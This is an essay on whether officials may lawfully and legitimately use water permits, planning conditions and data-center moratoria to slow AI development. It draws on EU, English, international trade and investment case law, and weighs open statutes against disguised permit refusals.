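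#### Proving that a rule works

Governments also need evidence. The Dutch town of Appingedam reserved an out-of-town shopping area for bulky goods, such as furniture and cars, to protect its town center. The property company Visser wanted to rent a building there to a discount shoe and clothing chain. In January 2018 the Court held that this aim could justify such a rule, but left the Dutch judges to decide whether this one was necessary and proportionate.

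VBK's *Brancheringsregels in bestemmingsplan* (2018), a Dutch law firm's note, reports that in June of that year the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, told the town to show, with research or other data, that keeping clothes shops out of the shopping area actually helped prevent empty shops in the center. The town commissioned research, and the Council of State accepted the rule in 2019 because the town's reason was real and it could document it.

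The Visser ruling also widened the group of companies that can use these arguments. The EU treaties' rules on setting up a business apply only to cross-border cases, and everyone in this case was Dutch. *Visser*, a scholarly commentary, explains that the Court relied instead on the Services Directive, a 2006 EU law, and applied its rules on setting up a business to purely domestic cases. The commentary describes this as a further loss of national freedom to regulate. The directive does not cover planning rules that bind businesses and private individuals alike, but a rule written for data centers would not qualify for that exception. The directive would probably cover a company that sells computing power, but it is less certain that it would cover a company that only trains its own models.

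The Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Handreiking dienstenrichtlijn en het omgevingsrecht* (2026) is an official guide to these requirements for Dutch authorities. It tells municipalities and provinces to notify the European Commission of planning rules that restrict services, and its section on consistency includes a "hypocrisy test".

Dutch national rules already keep data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and can draw 70 MW or more out of most of the country, with exceptions in two northern areas. The rules apply whatever the computers are used for, so a developer couldn't make the argument about cloud and AI sites that defeats the invented water limit. The developer might still ask for evidence that 10 hectares and 70 MW are the right thresholds.

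### Improper purposes in English law

English courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament because of its purpose, but they can cancel a decision if a minister, council or agency used a statutory power for a purpose Parliament didn't intend.

The modern British rule comes from *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968). Dairy farmers in southeast England thought the national milk board paid them too little. The minister could send their complaint to an independent committee but refused, partly because he would face pressure to act if the committee agreed with the farmers. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he had to use his discretion to promote "the policy and objects of the Act", and that avoiding political embarrassment wasn't one of them. The minister then sent the complaint to the committee, which sided with the farmers, but he declined to follow its advice, as the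 Act allowed.

*Wheeler v Leicester City Council* (1985) is closer to an attempt to pressure an AI company. Three players from Leicester's rugby club had joined an England tour of South Africa, which was then under apartheid. The council wanted the club to condemn the tour, and when the club didn't go far enough, the council banned it from a city sports ground for a year. The House of Lords agreed that the council could consider race relations when it managed its land, but held that it couldn't use its power over the ground to punish a club that had broken no law. A city that cut a lawful data center's water supply because the owner refused to stop training a model would be doing much the same.

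#### Mixed purposes

Officials often have both a proper and an improper purpose. In *R v Inner London Education Authority, ex parte Westminster City Council* (1986), the education authority hired an advertising agency for a campaign about government limits on its spending. The law let the authority inform the public but not win people over to its side, and it wanted to do both. The judge asked whether the improper purpose had materially influenced the decision, found that it had, and ruled the decision unlawful.

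An improper purpose is easier to prove under the English test than under the EU's main-purpose test. If a third of the reason for a decision was improper, an EU institution's decision would survive the challenge, but an English council's might not. English judges haven't always been so strict. In 1905 the House of Lords let Westminster's council build underground toilets with a pedestrian subway connecting them to both sides of the street, although the railway company next door said the council had wanted only the toilets. The Lords allowed the project because the subway was a genuine purpose.

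Since 2015, English courts have also had to refuse a remedy, except in rare cases, if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. A court would therefore probably leave a water limit in place if the authority could show that it would have imposed the same limit just to protect the aquifer. The claimant has one advantage over an American developer, because English public bodies must explain candidly to the court how they reached a decision and can't rely on the official record alone.

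#### Planning conditions

A council may attach conditions to a planning permission, within limits that the Lords set in *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1981). A company had permission to use two old aircraft hangars as warehouses, on condition that it demolished them after ten years. The Lords held that a condition must:

1. serve a planning purpose and not some hidden one;

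2. fairly and reasonably relate to the development;

3. not be so unreasonable that no sensible authority would impose it.

Removing ugly buildings from the countryside was a planning purpose, but it had nothing to do with using the hangars for storage, so the condition was invalid.

In 2019 the UK Supreme Court applied the same ideas to a wind turbine in Gloucestershire. The developer had promised 4% of its income to a community fund, and the council counted the promise in the turbine's favor. The Court canceled the planning permission because the money could be spent on things unrelated to the turbine or land use. For the same reason, a council couldn't weigh a data center developer's offer to fund AI safety research. A condition that capped the size of training runs would probably fail the first of the *Newbury* requirements, because it would regulate computation rather than land use.

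A condition limiting the AI site to 1 million litres of water a day would pass more easily. Saving water is a planning purpose, and the condition relates directly to the cooling system. If the cloud data center and the paper mill got their permissions years earlier, the council could explain why they have no such limit, because councils generally can't add conditions to an existing permission without paying compensation. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that English law has no separate rule that authorities must treat like cases alike, so unequal treatment matters only if it is irrational.

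If the council had imposed the limit on the AI site and a month later approved the cloud data center without one, the owner would have a stronger case, especially if there were emails about slowing AI. The owner might still prefer to appeal to a planning inspector, who decides afresh whether the condition is justified. The council's motive would then hardly matter, and the inspector could remove or change the limit.

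### Whales and scientific research

The International Court of Justice considered an accusation of false purpose in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). A 1946 treaty regulates whaling, and in 1982 its members agreed to stop commercial hunting. The treaty still lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and sell the meat. Japan accepted the halt after the 1986–87 season and began a research program the next season. Under that program, Japan killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years, and it started a second program in 2005. Australia sued Japan in 2010.

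Australia had evidence that suggested Japan had a hidden motive for its whaling. The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* records that a Japanese official said in 1983 that the aim was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan answered that Australia had taken such statements out of context, and that Japan needed the data to show whether the halt to commercial whaling was justified.

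The judges didn't settle that argument. They observed that governments often pursue several goals at once, and held that the motives of individual officials do not decide whether a program is for research. They asked whether the program's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They considered the choice of lethal methods, how the program set its sample sizes, how many whales it actually killed compared with its targets, its planned length, its scientific output and whether it worked with related projects. Japan had to explain the objective basis for its permits.

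The research objectives alone had to justify the scale of Japan's whaling program. The government could sell the meat to fund research, but it couldn't raise money by killing more whales than the research needed.

Japan lost on these facts. It had planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. It killed no humpbacks and very few fin whales, and its minke catch fell to 103 in one season. Yet it kept the same research objectives and said it could still meet them, which suggested it had never needed such large samples. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling*, written by the winning side, the Court moved away from the technical question of what counts as science. ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*, a summary by an environmental law group, says that Japan had to revoke its permits and could not issue more under that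 program.

The judgment didn't prohibit a better-designed program, and Japan began a smaller one in 2015. In 2019, Japan left the treaty and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

The Court was interpreting particular words in one treaty, so its test doesn't automatically apply to data centers, but it could be useful wherever a treaty allows a measure only for a certain purpose. To test the invented limit, judges would ask how much water the aquifer can spare. If hydrologists found that 2 million litres a day per site was safe, the need to protect the aquifer wouldn't explain a limit of 1 million, and officials couldn't use their fear of AI to justify the stricter limit. The exempt cloud data center would also count against the government, because officials trying to save the aquifer wouldn't ignore a third of the pumping.

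### Disguised restrictions on trade

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, limits how governments restrict trade in goods. Article XX allows exceptions, including for measures necessary to protect life or health and for measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. A conservation measure qualifies only if the government also restricts domestic production or consumption. Under any exception, the government may not apply the measure as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries with similar conditions, or as a "disguised restriction on international trade".

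WTO judges also give more weight to a measure's design than to legislators' motives. In a 1996 case about Japanese taxes on spirits, the WTO's Appellate Body said a panel needn't sort through legislators' reasons and could usually find a protective purpose in the "design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of the measure.

In a 2007 case, the Appellate Body applied this test to Brazil's ban on imports of retreaded tires. Brazil argued that waste tires collect water in which disease-carrying mosquitoes breed, and the Appellate Body accepted that the ban could be necessary to protect health. But Brazil exempted retreaded tires from its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc because a Mercosur tribunal had ruled that it must. Brazil lost because this reason, though real, was unrelated to health. As with Austria's group practices, the exemption made the rule fail even though the judges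 had accepted its aim.

The invented limit restricts a building, not an imported product, so the GATT would seldom apply to it. The GATT could apply to a ban on importing or exporting AI chips, as the Senate bill proposes, but the US government would more likely defend that ban under the GATT's separate exception for national security.

A parallel agreement on services covers foreign companies that set up in another country. It has the same condition about disguised restrictions, and it has an exception for health but none for conserving natural resources. Suppose an American company owned the AI site and a local company owned the cloud data center. If the host country had promised equal treatment for foreign computing companies, the United States could complain, and the host would have to argue that its water limit protects health. That argument might succeed if people drank from the aquifer.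 Exempting the local company from the limit would still be hard to defend, even if officials were sincerely concerned about water.

Only governments can bring WTO cases. A government that loses can block the result by appealing, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. Many WTO members have agreed to use a substitute appeal process among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

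### Foreign investors and environmental refusals

Many countries have treaties that let foreign investors sue them before an arbitration tribunal. The treaties typically promise investors "fair and equitable treatment", as well as compensation if the government takes their investment, directly or in effect. These tribunals have looked into the true reasons for environmental decisions more freely than most courts.

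*Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003) concerned a hazardous waste landfill that a Spanish company had bought near Hermosillo. In 1998 Mexico's environmental agency refused to renew the landfill's permit and closed the site, citing breaches such as accepting too much waste. Another Mexican authority had already reviewed those breaches and found no serious danger to health or the environment. The tribunal concluded that the agency had really acted because of local political opposition to the landfill. It said such opposition might justify closure in a serious emergency, but found no emergency and ordered Mexico to pay about $5.5 million.

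Canada lost *Bilcon v. Canada* (2015) even though its officials had hidden nothing. An American family and its company wanted to open a basalt quarry and a shipping terminal on the coast of Nova Scotia. After a long environmental review, an expert panel advised against the project, mainly because it conflicted with the community's "core values", and the federal and provincial governments followed the advice. Two of the three arbitrators held that Canada had broken its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico. Canadian law required the panel to assess the project's likely significant effects after mitigation, but the panel had used a different standard without warning the company.

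The third arbitrator, Donald McRae, thought that at most the panel had made a mistake under Canadian law, which a Canadian court could have corrected. He warned that the ruling would discourage environmental review panels from giving weight to what communities value. His objection is serious, because few governments would want to pay damages each time a review panel misread its instructions. The investors asked for more than $400 million, but in 2019 the tribunal awarded them only $7 million because they hadn't proved that the quarry would otherwise have gone ahead.

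Officials who wanted to stop a foreign-owned data center because of AI would be open to a challenge under either ruling. If they cited AI in an environmental decision, the owner could rely on *Bilcon*, since no environmental statute tells officials to consider AI. If they gave a weak environmental reason instead, the owner could rely on *Tecmed*.

A suspicion of bad motives isn't enough, however. Methanex, a Canadian methanol producer, claimed that California had banned the gasoline additive MTBE to help the American ethanol industry. It cited the governor's private dinner with an ethanol company and the company's donations to his campaign. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2005. A university study had found that MTBE was contaminating water, other scientists had reviewed the study, and the public had been able to comment. A water limit based on a proper study of the aquifer would also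 be hard to challenge.

The owner of the AI site probably couldn't claim that the government had taken its investment, because a data center that has to install dry cooling keeps nearly all its value. It could argue that singling out AI sites was unfair and seek the cost of the new cooling system. If the owner won, the tribunal would normally award money and leave the limit in force.

Many AI companies couldn't bring a claim under an investment treaty. The United States has no such treaty with the UK or Germany, although it has one with Poland. Since 2018 the Court of Justice has also barred EU investors from using investment tribunals against EU governments, so a French company that objected to a Dutch water limit would have to go to the Dutch courts.

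## Is it legitimate to use environmental law to pursue AI safety?

When a court upholds a decision about a data center, it finds that officials had the power to make the decision and followed the rules. Legitimacy also depends on whether they were fair and candid. Roughly, a decision is legitimate if the people it disadvantages still have good reason to accept it, because the right body made it, treated them like others in their position and told them why.

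Legitimacy is a separate question from legality. Hill County's pause in Texas was legitimate because the county was open about its reasons, but it probably exceeded the county's powers. A water agency that hides its aim of slowing AI acts illegitimately, even though it may win in court. Judges have good reasons not to search for hidden motives, but those reasons don't excuse an official who misleads the public.

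### Four cases, from open to concealed

- The open statute. Congress passes S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill that would halt construction until new laws protect the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence". In Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the sponsors call it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". Nobody has to guess what they want.

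- The permit suit. An AI safety group finds a data center running gas turbines without a permit near its members' homes, and sues the operator. The group would never have looked at the site if the company weren't training a frontier model there. The group is invented, but such violations are not far-fetched. According to Ruddock (2025), in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, environmental groups flew a thermal camera over xAI's first Memphis site to count the turbines running without permits.

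- The mixed pause. A state legislature pauses large data centers for a year. Some members worry about wells and electricity bills, some about jobs or loss of control of AI, and many about several of these at once.

- The disguised refusal. An official refuses the 100 MW example site a water permit, citing the aquifer, and tells colleagues privately that the aim is to slow AI.

Groups that campaign for a pause in AI development mostly ask governments to restrict the models themselves, without relying on water permits. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, the founder of PauseAI US describes lobbying for an international treaty that would pause frontier development until there is representative oversight. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a San Francisco march on 21 March 2026, apparently the largest AI safety protest in US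 history, with speeches outside Anthropic's headquarters.

### Real harms and missing laws

People who defend using environmental law for AI safety can point out that data centers do cause harm. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, bases its case on electricity bills, air and water. When a data center joins the grid in one town, bills can rise across the utility's whole region. A developer that meets resistance can also move nearby, as xAI did when it crossed from Memphis into Mississippi, where its turbines affect the same people. AI Now concludes that a single town can't solve the problem. It wants a temporary national halt while states and utility commissions write rules, and it wants Congress to leave stricter local rules in force.

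Ruddock, who works for the advocacy group Free Press, adds that residents often can't find out what a site consumes. When a newspaper asked for the water use of Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, the city sued to keep the figures secret because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

How far this argument applies depends on the scale of the harm. A critic of the Senate bill at ZNetwork, a left-wing site, says data centers account for 0.1% of the world's freshwater consumption and farming for 90%, and that a golf course uses about as much water as many large data centers. The critic accepts that data centers do real local harm in places like Memphis. Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI and also writes about misleading claims about data centers, thinks most communities would choose to allow data centers if they knew all the drawbacks and benefits.

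On this evidence, real harm fully justifies the permit suit and can justify a pause around a stressed aquifer or an overloaded grid. It gives weaker support to a halt in every state, where the case rests mostly on AI Now's point about shared electricity bills. It gives no support to the disguised refusal, because an official can refuse the permit for lack of water alone if the aquifer is short, and otherwise has no harm to cite.

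Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez argue more from the lack of AI law. Sanders says Congress is "way behind" in understanding AI, and Ocasio-Cortez blames the lack of federal legislation for harms that range from sexual deepfakes to higher electricity bills. Environmental and planning law already gives the public ways to object. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) points out that every data center needs a planning application, a zoning decision, a water permit and elected officials willing to approve it. The organizer Astra Taylor describes local fights as using an "industry chokepoint" to force a debate about who governs AI, according to Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. Kelley, in *Globalize the Resistance to AI*, wants the movement to become "the people's off switch".

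Opponents answer that Congress should regulate the technology itself. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, a statement from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes the bill, Omaar argues that a sincere safety policy would focus on testing models and on transparency. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge makes a similar point in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Purser calls the moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit computing, and limits computing to pause capabilities. Congress could instead fund a safety institute with the power to evaluate frontier models, or protect employees who report dangers.

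These proposals are better aimed at the danger, but they don't show that Sanders is insincere, because in his bill he also asks for federal review of AI products before release. A harder question for him is why a Congress willing to pass S. 4214 wouldn't simply pass the AI law. One possible answer is that the halt would end only when Congress passed the other laws, which would give AI companies a strong reason to stop opposing them. This is hard bargaining, but Congress would be doing it openly and has the authority to regulate AI.

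A water official can't rely on this argument, because when a legislature fails to act on AI, its power doesn't pass to the officials who handle permits. The argument is also weaker in the EU and California, which already have laws on frontier AI.

### Mixed motives

Politicians usually have more than one reason for supporting a bill. In the comments on Purser's Asterisk article, one reader defended the Senate bill as coalition building. The reader compared it to the campaign for more housing, which unites developers, young renters, libertarians who care about property rights and socialists who care about the cost of living. Some of these people dislike each other, but few people would call a housing law illegitimate because its supporters had different reasons for voting for it.

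Data center opponents are at least as varied. Spotlight PA (2026) counts more than 800 groups in 49 states and finds that people in the same local fight may be motivated by light pollution, greenhouse gases or existential fears about AI. Food & Water Watch (2026) puts fossil fuels and water first in its case for a moratorium, then adds lost jobs, social instability and corporate consolidation. In October, one of its partner organizations used a Common Dreams article, *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, to ask Democrats to support both a data center moratorium and a ban on AI "superintelligence" (systems that far exceed human abilities). All of these reasons are public, so voters who share only some of them know their allies' other reasons.

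Not every opponent of a data center supports AI safety, though. In the survey that Waging Nonviolence describes, concern about AI's environmental impact was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, concern about job losses was a much weaker one, and concern about extinction risk was the weakest. Masley finds the same pattern in a poll by the news site Heatmap, in which very few people who wrote down their reasons for opposing data centers mentioned anything like AI safety.

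*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that people "latch onto" water and noise because they already distrust AI, technology companies, big money and new construction. As evidence, it notes that data centers now poll worse than coal plants, which do far more physical damage, and that arguments about costs and benefits change few minds. But it too attributes only a small part of the opposition to extinction risk. It quotes an analysis of a Gallup survey that attributes at most 41% of the opposition to worries related to AI, and 14% to negative views of AI itself.

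If voters mainly care about water, a legislator who backs a pause to slow AI is also using their support for another goal. If voters actually object to AI, a legislator who talks only about water is hiding a motive they share. Either way, the legislator has little to lose by citing both water and slowing AI as reasons for the pause.

### Are the stated reasons honest?

Omaar accuses the sponsors of starting with the moratorium and then casting "a net of disparate fears" wide enough to build support for it. The timeline gives this some support, because Sanders kept backing a moratorium while changing which reasons he emphasized. He first called for a national moratorium in December 2025, citing jobs, children's development and the unregulated growth of AI (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). In February he welcomed a moratorium in Denver in a statement from his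 Senate office, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*. He began with land, water and electricity costs, then said these "are not the only reasons" and went on to job losses and AI escaping human control. The findings in his March bill are almost all about AI.

The same timeline would fit a senator who was worried about AI from the start and welcomed allies as he found them. Purser, who opposes the bill, thinks the senator's concern is sincere. But in a reply to readers at Asterisk, Purser called it revealing that the February statement led with electricity and the environment while the bill led with existential risk. That is a fair criticism of emphasis, but the statement is only a few paragraphs long and gives all three reasons, whereas the disguised refusal would not disclose the official's.

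Masley makes a more general argument for honesty. He imagines someone in the 1930s who hears about the discovery of the neutron and realizes that nuclear weapons may be possible. If that person wins supporters with emotional tricks, others will use tricks too, and by the time the weapons arrive, society will have divided into camps that can't learn from each other. He thinks AI safety is in a similar position. Its advocates ask people to believe extraordinary things about the future, so it is especially important that they not mislead people about things that are easy to check, such as how much water a building uses.

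Masley objects to false claims, and he says he knows of no AI safety group that makes them about data centers. His objection doesn't apply to the permit suit as long as the group reports the emissions accurately, but it rules out the disguised refusal if the official invents a shortage. If the shortage is real, each sentence in the decision may be true, but the developer still can't tell what would change the official's mind.

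### Who is competent to decide?

A water agency employs people who can model an aquifer, but neither it nor a county planning board has anyone who can test whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon. An official at either office who tries to slow AI is acting on a personal opinion about a subject outside the office's expertise, and experts who disagree have no chance to respond.

Taylor would say that experts shouldn't have the last word. She argues that democratic control includes the right to decide that "we don't need this technology" anywhere. This argument works for elected legislatures, and perhaps for a city council that debates the matter in public, but not for a permit official, whom nobody chose to decide about AI.

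Even when a legislature imposes a pause, it has to use the time to learn something. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Brookings, 2026) argues that pauses help only if officials spend them gathering data, making developers disclose more and working with residents. The paper is mainly about communities and their electricity, water and air, but its point applies with more force to AI safety, because a state could spend a year studying its grid and learn nothing more about AI models. S. 4214 does somewhat better, since Congress would have to create a federal review before the halt ended.

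The objection hardly applies to the permit suit, because the judge in that case decides whether the turbines need a permit and how much they emit, and judges have decided such questions for decades.

### Who bears the burden?

In *Data center bans don't protect communities. They paralyze them* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Robert Mayo, a researcher at North Dakota State University, compares two data center projects in his state, both of which a blanket ban would freeze. In Williston, Atlas Power built 800 feet from homes, overwhelmed the local grid and ignored complaints until the county commission voted to cut off its power. In Ellendale, Applied Digital chose a remote site, held town meetings first and bought wind power that had no other outlet, which he says cut local electricity costs by $5 million in a year.

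This is a good argument against a long ban, but it is weaker against a short pause, because a government still writing its rules may not yet know how to tell good projects from bad ones. Exemptions can help. Maine's governor vetoed her state's moratorium because it did not exempt a project with strong local support.

A rule aimed only at AI creates the reverse problem, because it treats similar sites differently. A water limit that applies to an AI data center but not to the cloud data center next door is unfair even if a court would uphold it.

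A law openly based on safety should distinguish between data centers by how dangerous the work in them is, even when their footprints are similar. S. 4214 does this badly because it spares existing training clusters. Masley expects restrictions on construction to make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users without much effect on the training runs he worries about. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked projects moved elsewhere. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, also warns of "rationing access to digital services." The group has an obvious interest in saying so, but Masley, who fears the industry's products, largely agrees on this point.

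AI safety therefore can't do much to justify brief local pauses, because they improve it so little. They have to be justified by their benefits to the people nearby.

### Will people stop trusting safety arguments?

*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* appeared on LessWrong in March 2026, before the text of the bill was published. The writer shares Sanders's fears about loss of control but expects the moratorium to delay frontier AI by months at best, and thinks the greater risk is political. Much of the opposition to data centers rests on claims about water and energy that the writer considers wrong. If the public comes to associate AI safety with those claims and with left-wing populism, opponents can dismiss every later proposal as "environmentalism dressed up in safety language". The writer would prefer a treaty that bans superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring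 the computation in data centers.

The essay also describes how the moratorium could turn out well. The bill might make it respectable to discuss a pause and then fail to pass, or a halt of 6 to 12 months might postpone the most important decisions until a more competent administration is in office.

Events since March have weakened part of this argument, because restricting data centers no longer looks like a left-wing cause. Texas's Republican governor paused data center approvals in August, and the Republican congresswoman Nancy Mace has supported a moratorium in South Carolina. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Common Dreams, 55% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their communities. But Texas acted because of concerns about its grid, so its pause doesn't show whether conservatives have become more or less willing to regulate AI models.

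Masley worries that, regardless of party, voters may come to see a moratorium as the toughest position on AI and the regulation of models as a compromise with the companies. A politician who had backed a pause could then claim to have dealt with AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a related point in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026). They think local opponents have legitimate grievances but that the focus on buildings hides the larger problem of AI companies' power. By contrast, Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told the Inquirer that if the White House's limited rules failed, "plan B is Bernie". On his account, the threat of a moratorium gives the industry's allies a reason to accept moderate regulation.

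Nobody has good evidence yet on which effect is larger. The disguised refusal is easier to judge. If the official's emails came out, developers would quote them at every later hearing, including those where the water shortage was real and the agency had no other motive. Environmental agencies depend on people believing their measurements, and the official would have lost the agency some of that trust for a cause it doesn't serve.

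### What happens when the data center runs clean?

An environmental objection to a data center ends when the operator fixes the problem. Many environmental groups would welcome the fix, but it would do nothing for an AI safety group's own cause. Purser notes that the Natural Resources Defense Council recently supported its first nuclear project, which will power a data center, and that it sees data centers as customers that could pay for new clean power and grid upgrades.

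A coalition between the two is therefore likely to break up when it succeeds. The safety group in the permit suit can accept this. It enforced a law that the operator was breaking, the neighbors get cleaner air, and the group can go back to lobbying for laws about models. This is less of a risk for Sanders, because cleaner data centers alone wouldn't end the halt in S. 4214.

The official who hid the real reason for the refusal is in a worse position. If the developer switches to dry cooling and asks for a tenth of the water, the official has to grant the permit or find another objection. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* quotes a critic of the movement who says that compromise is impossible if opponents can't say what changes they would accept. That is too harsh on residents, who may simply not believe the company, but it is a fair criticism of a public official, who must give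 reasons, because the developer can act only on the reasons it gets.

### Three criteria

These arguments suggest three tests for whether a particular use of environmental law is legitimate.

The first question is whether the decision would stand without the safety motive. For a single official, the test is fairly clear. We can ask whether an official with no opinion about AI would have refused the same permit on the same evidence. For a legislature, counting motives doesn't work. Suppose 40 of 100 members vote for a pause because of water and power, 15 because of AI, and 45 vote against. The pause would fail without the 15, but a narrow majority always needs every group in it, so counting motives would make almost any coalition illegitimate. It makes more sense to ask whether the evidence about water and power would justify the pause to someone who didn't care about AI.

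The second is whether equal footprints get equal treatment. Officials who say they are protecting an aquifer should be as strict with a bottling plant or golf course as with a data center that takes the same amount of water. This duty falls on governments, while private groups may choose which polluters to sue. A regulator that knew of ten sites with unpermitted turbines and pursued only the AI developer would need a good explanation.

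The third is whether the people making the decision disclose their motive, so that others can answer it and voters can judge it.

| Case | Would it stand without the safety motive? | Are equal footprints treated equally? | Is the motive disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open statute | Mostly not, but Congress may legislate for safety | Partly: large cloud sites are covered, other heavy industry is not | Yes |
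| Permit suit | Yes, if the violation is real | A private group need not sue everyone | Usually obvious from who is suing |
| Mixed pause | Depends on the evidence about water and power | Yes, if the threshold ignores what the computers do | Yes, if supporters say so |
| Disguised refusal | Only if the shortage is real | Only if similar users are refused too | No |

How much each criterion matters depends on who acts. Congress can fail the first and still act legitimately, because it has the authority to legislate on AI safety and doesn't need an environmental reason. It still owes the public disclosure. An agency must meet the first criterion because it has only the powers its statute gives it. The mixed pause can meet all three criteria, and the permit suit comes close enough that the motive behind it seems harmless.

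A disguised refusal isn't fully justified even if it passes the first two tests. If the aquifer is falling and the agency has refused every large user, the developer has lost nothing it was entitled to. But the official has still deceived the public about why the agency acted, though this is a much smaller wrong than inventing a shortage.

An official who refuses a permit out of fear of AI has the same reason as Vermont's legislators to keep quiet about it, because a refusal that cites AI is easier to overturn. But if stating the real reason would get the refusal overturned, the legislature usually hasn't given the office the power to decide on that basis. An official worried about what a model might do can decide the permit only on its effects on water, or pass the file to a colleague, and raise those concerns with the legislature.
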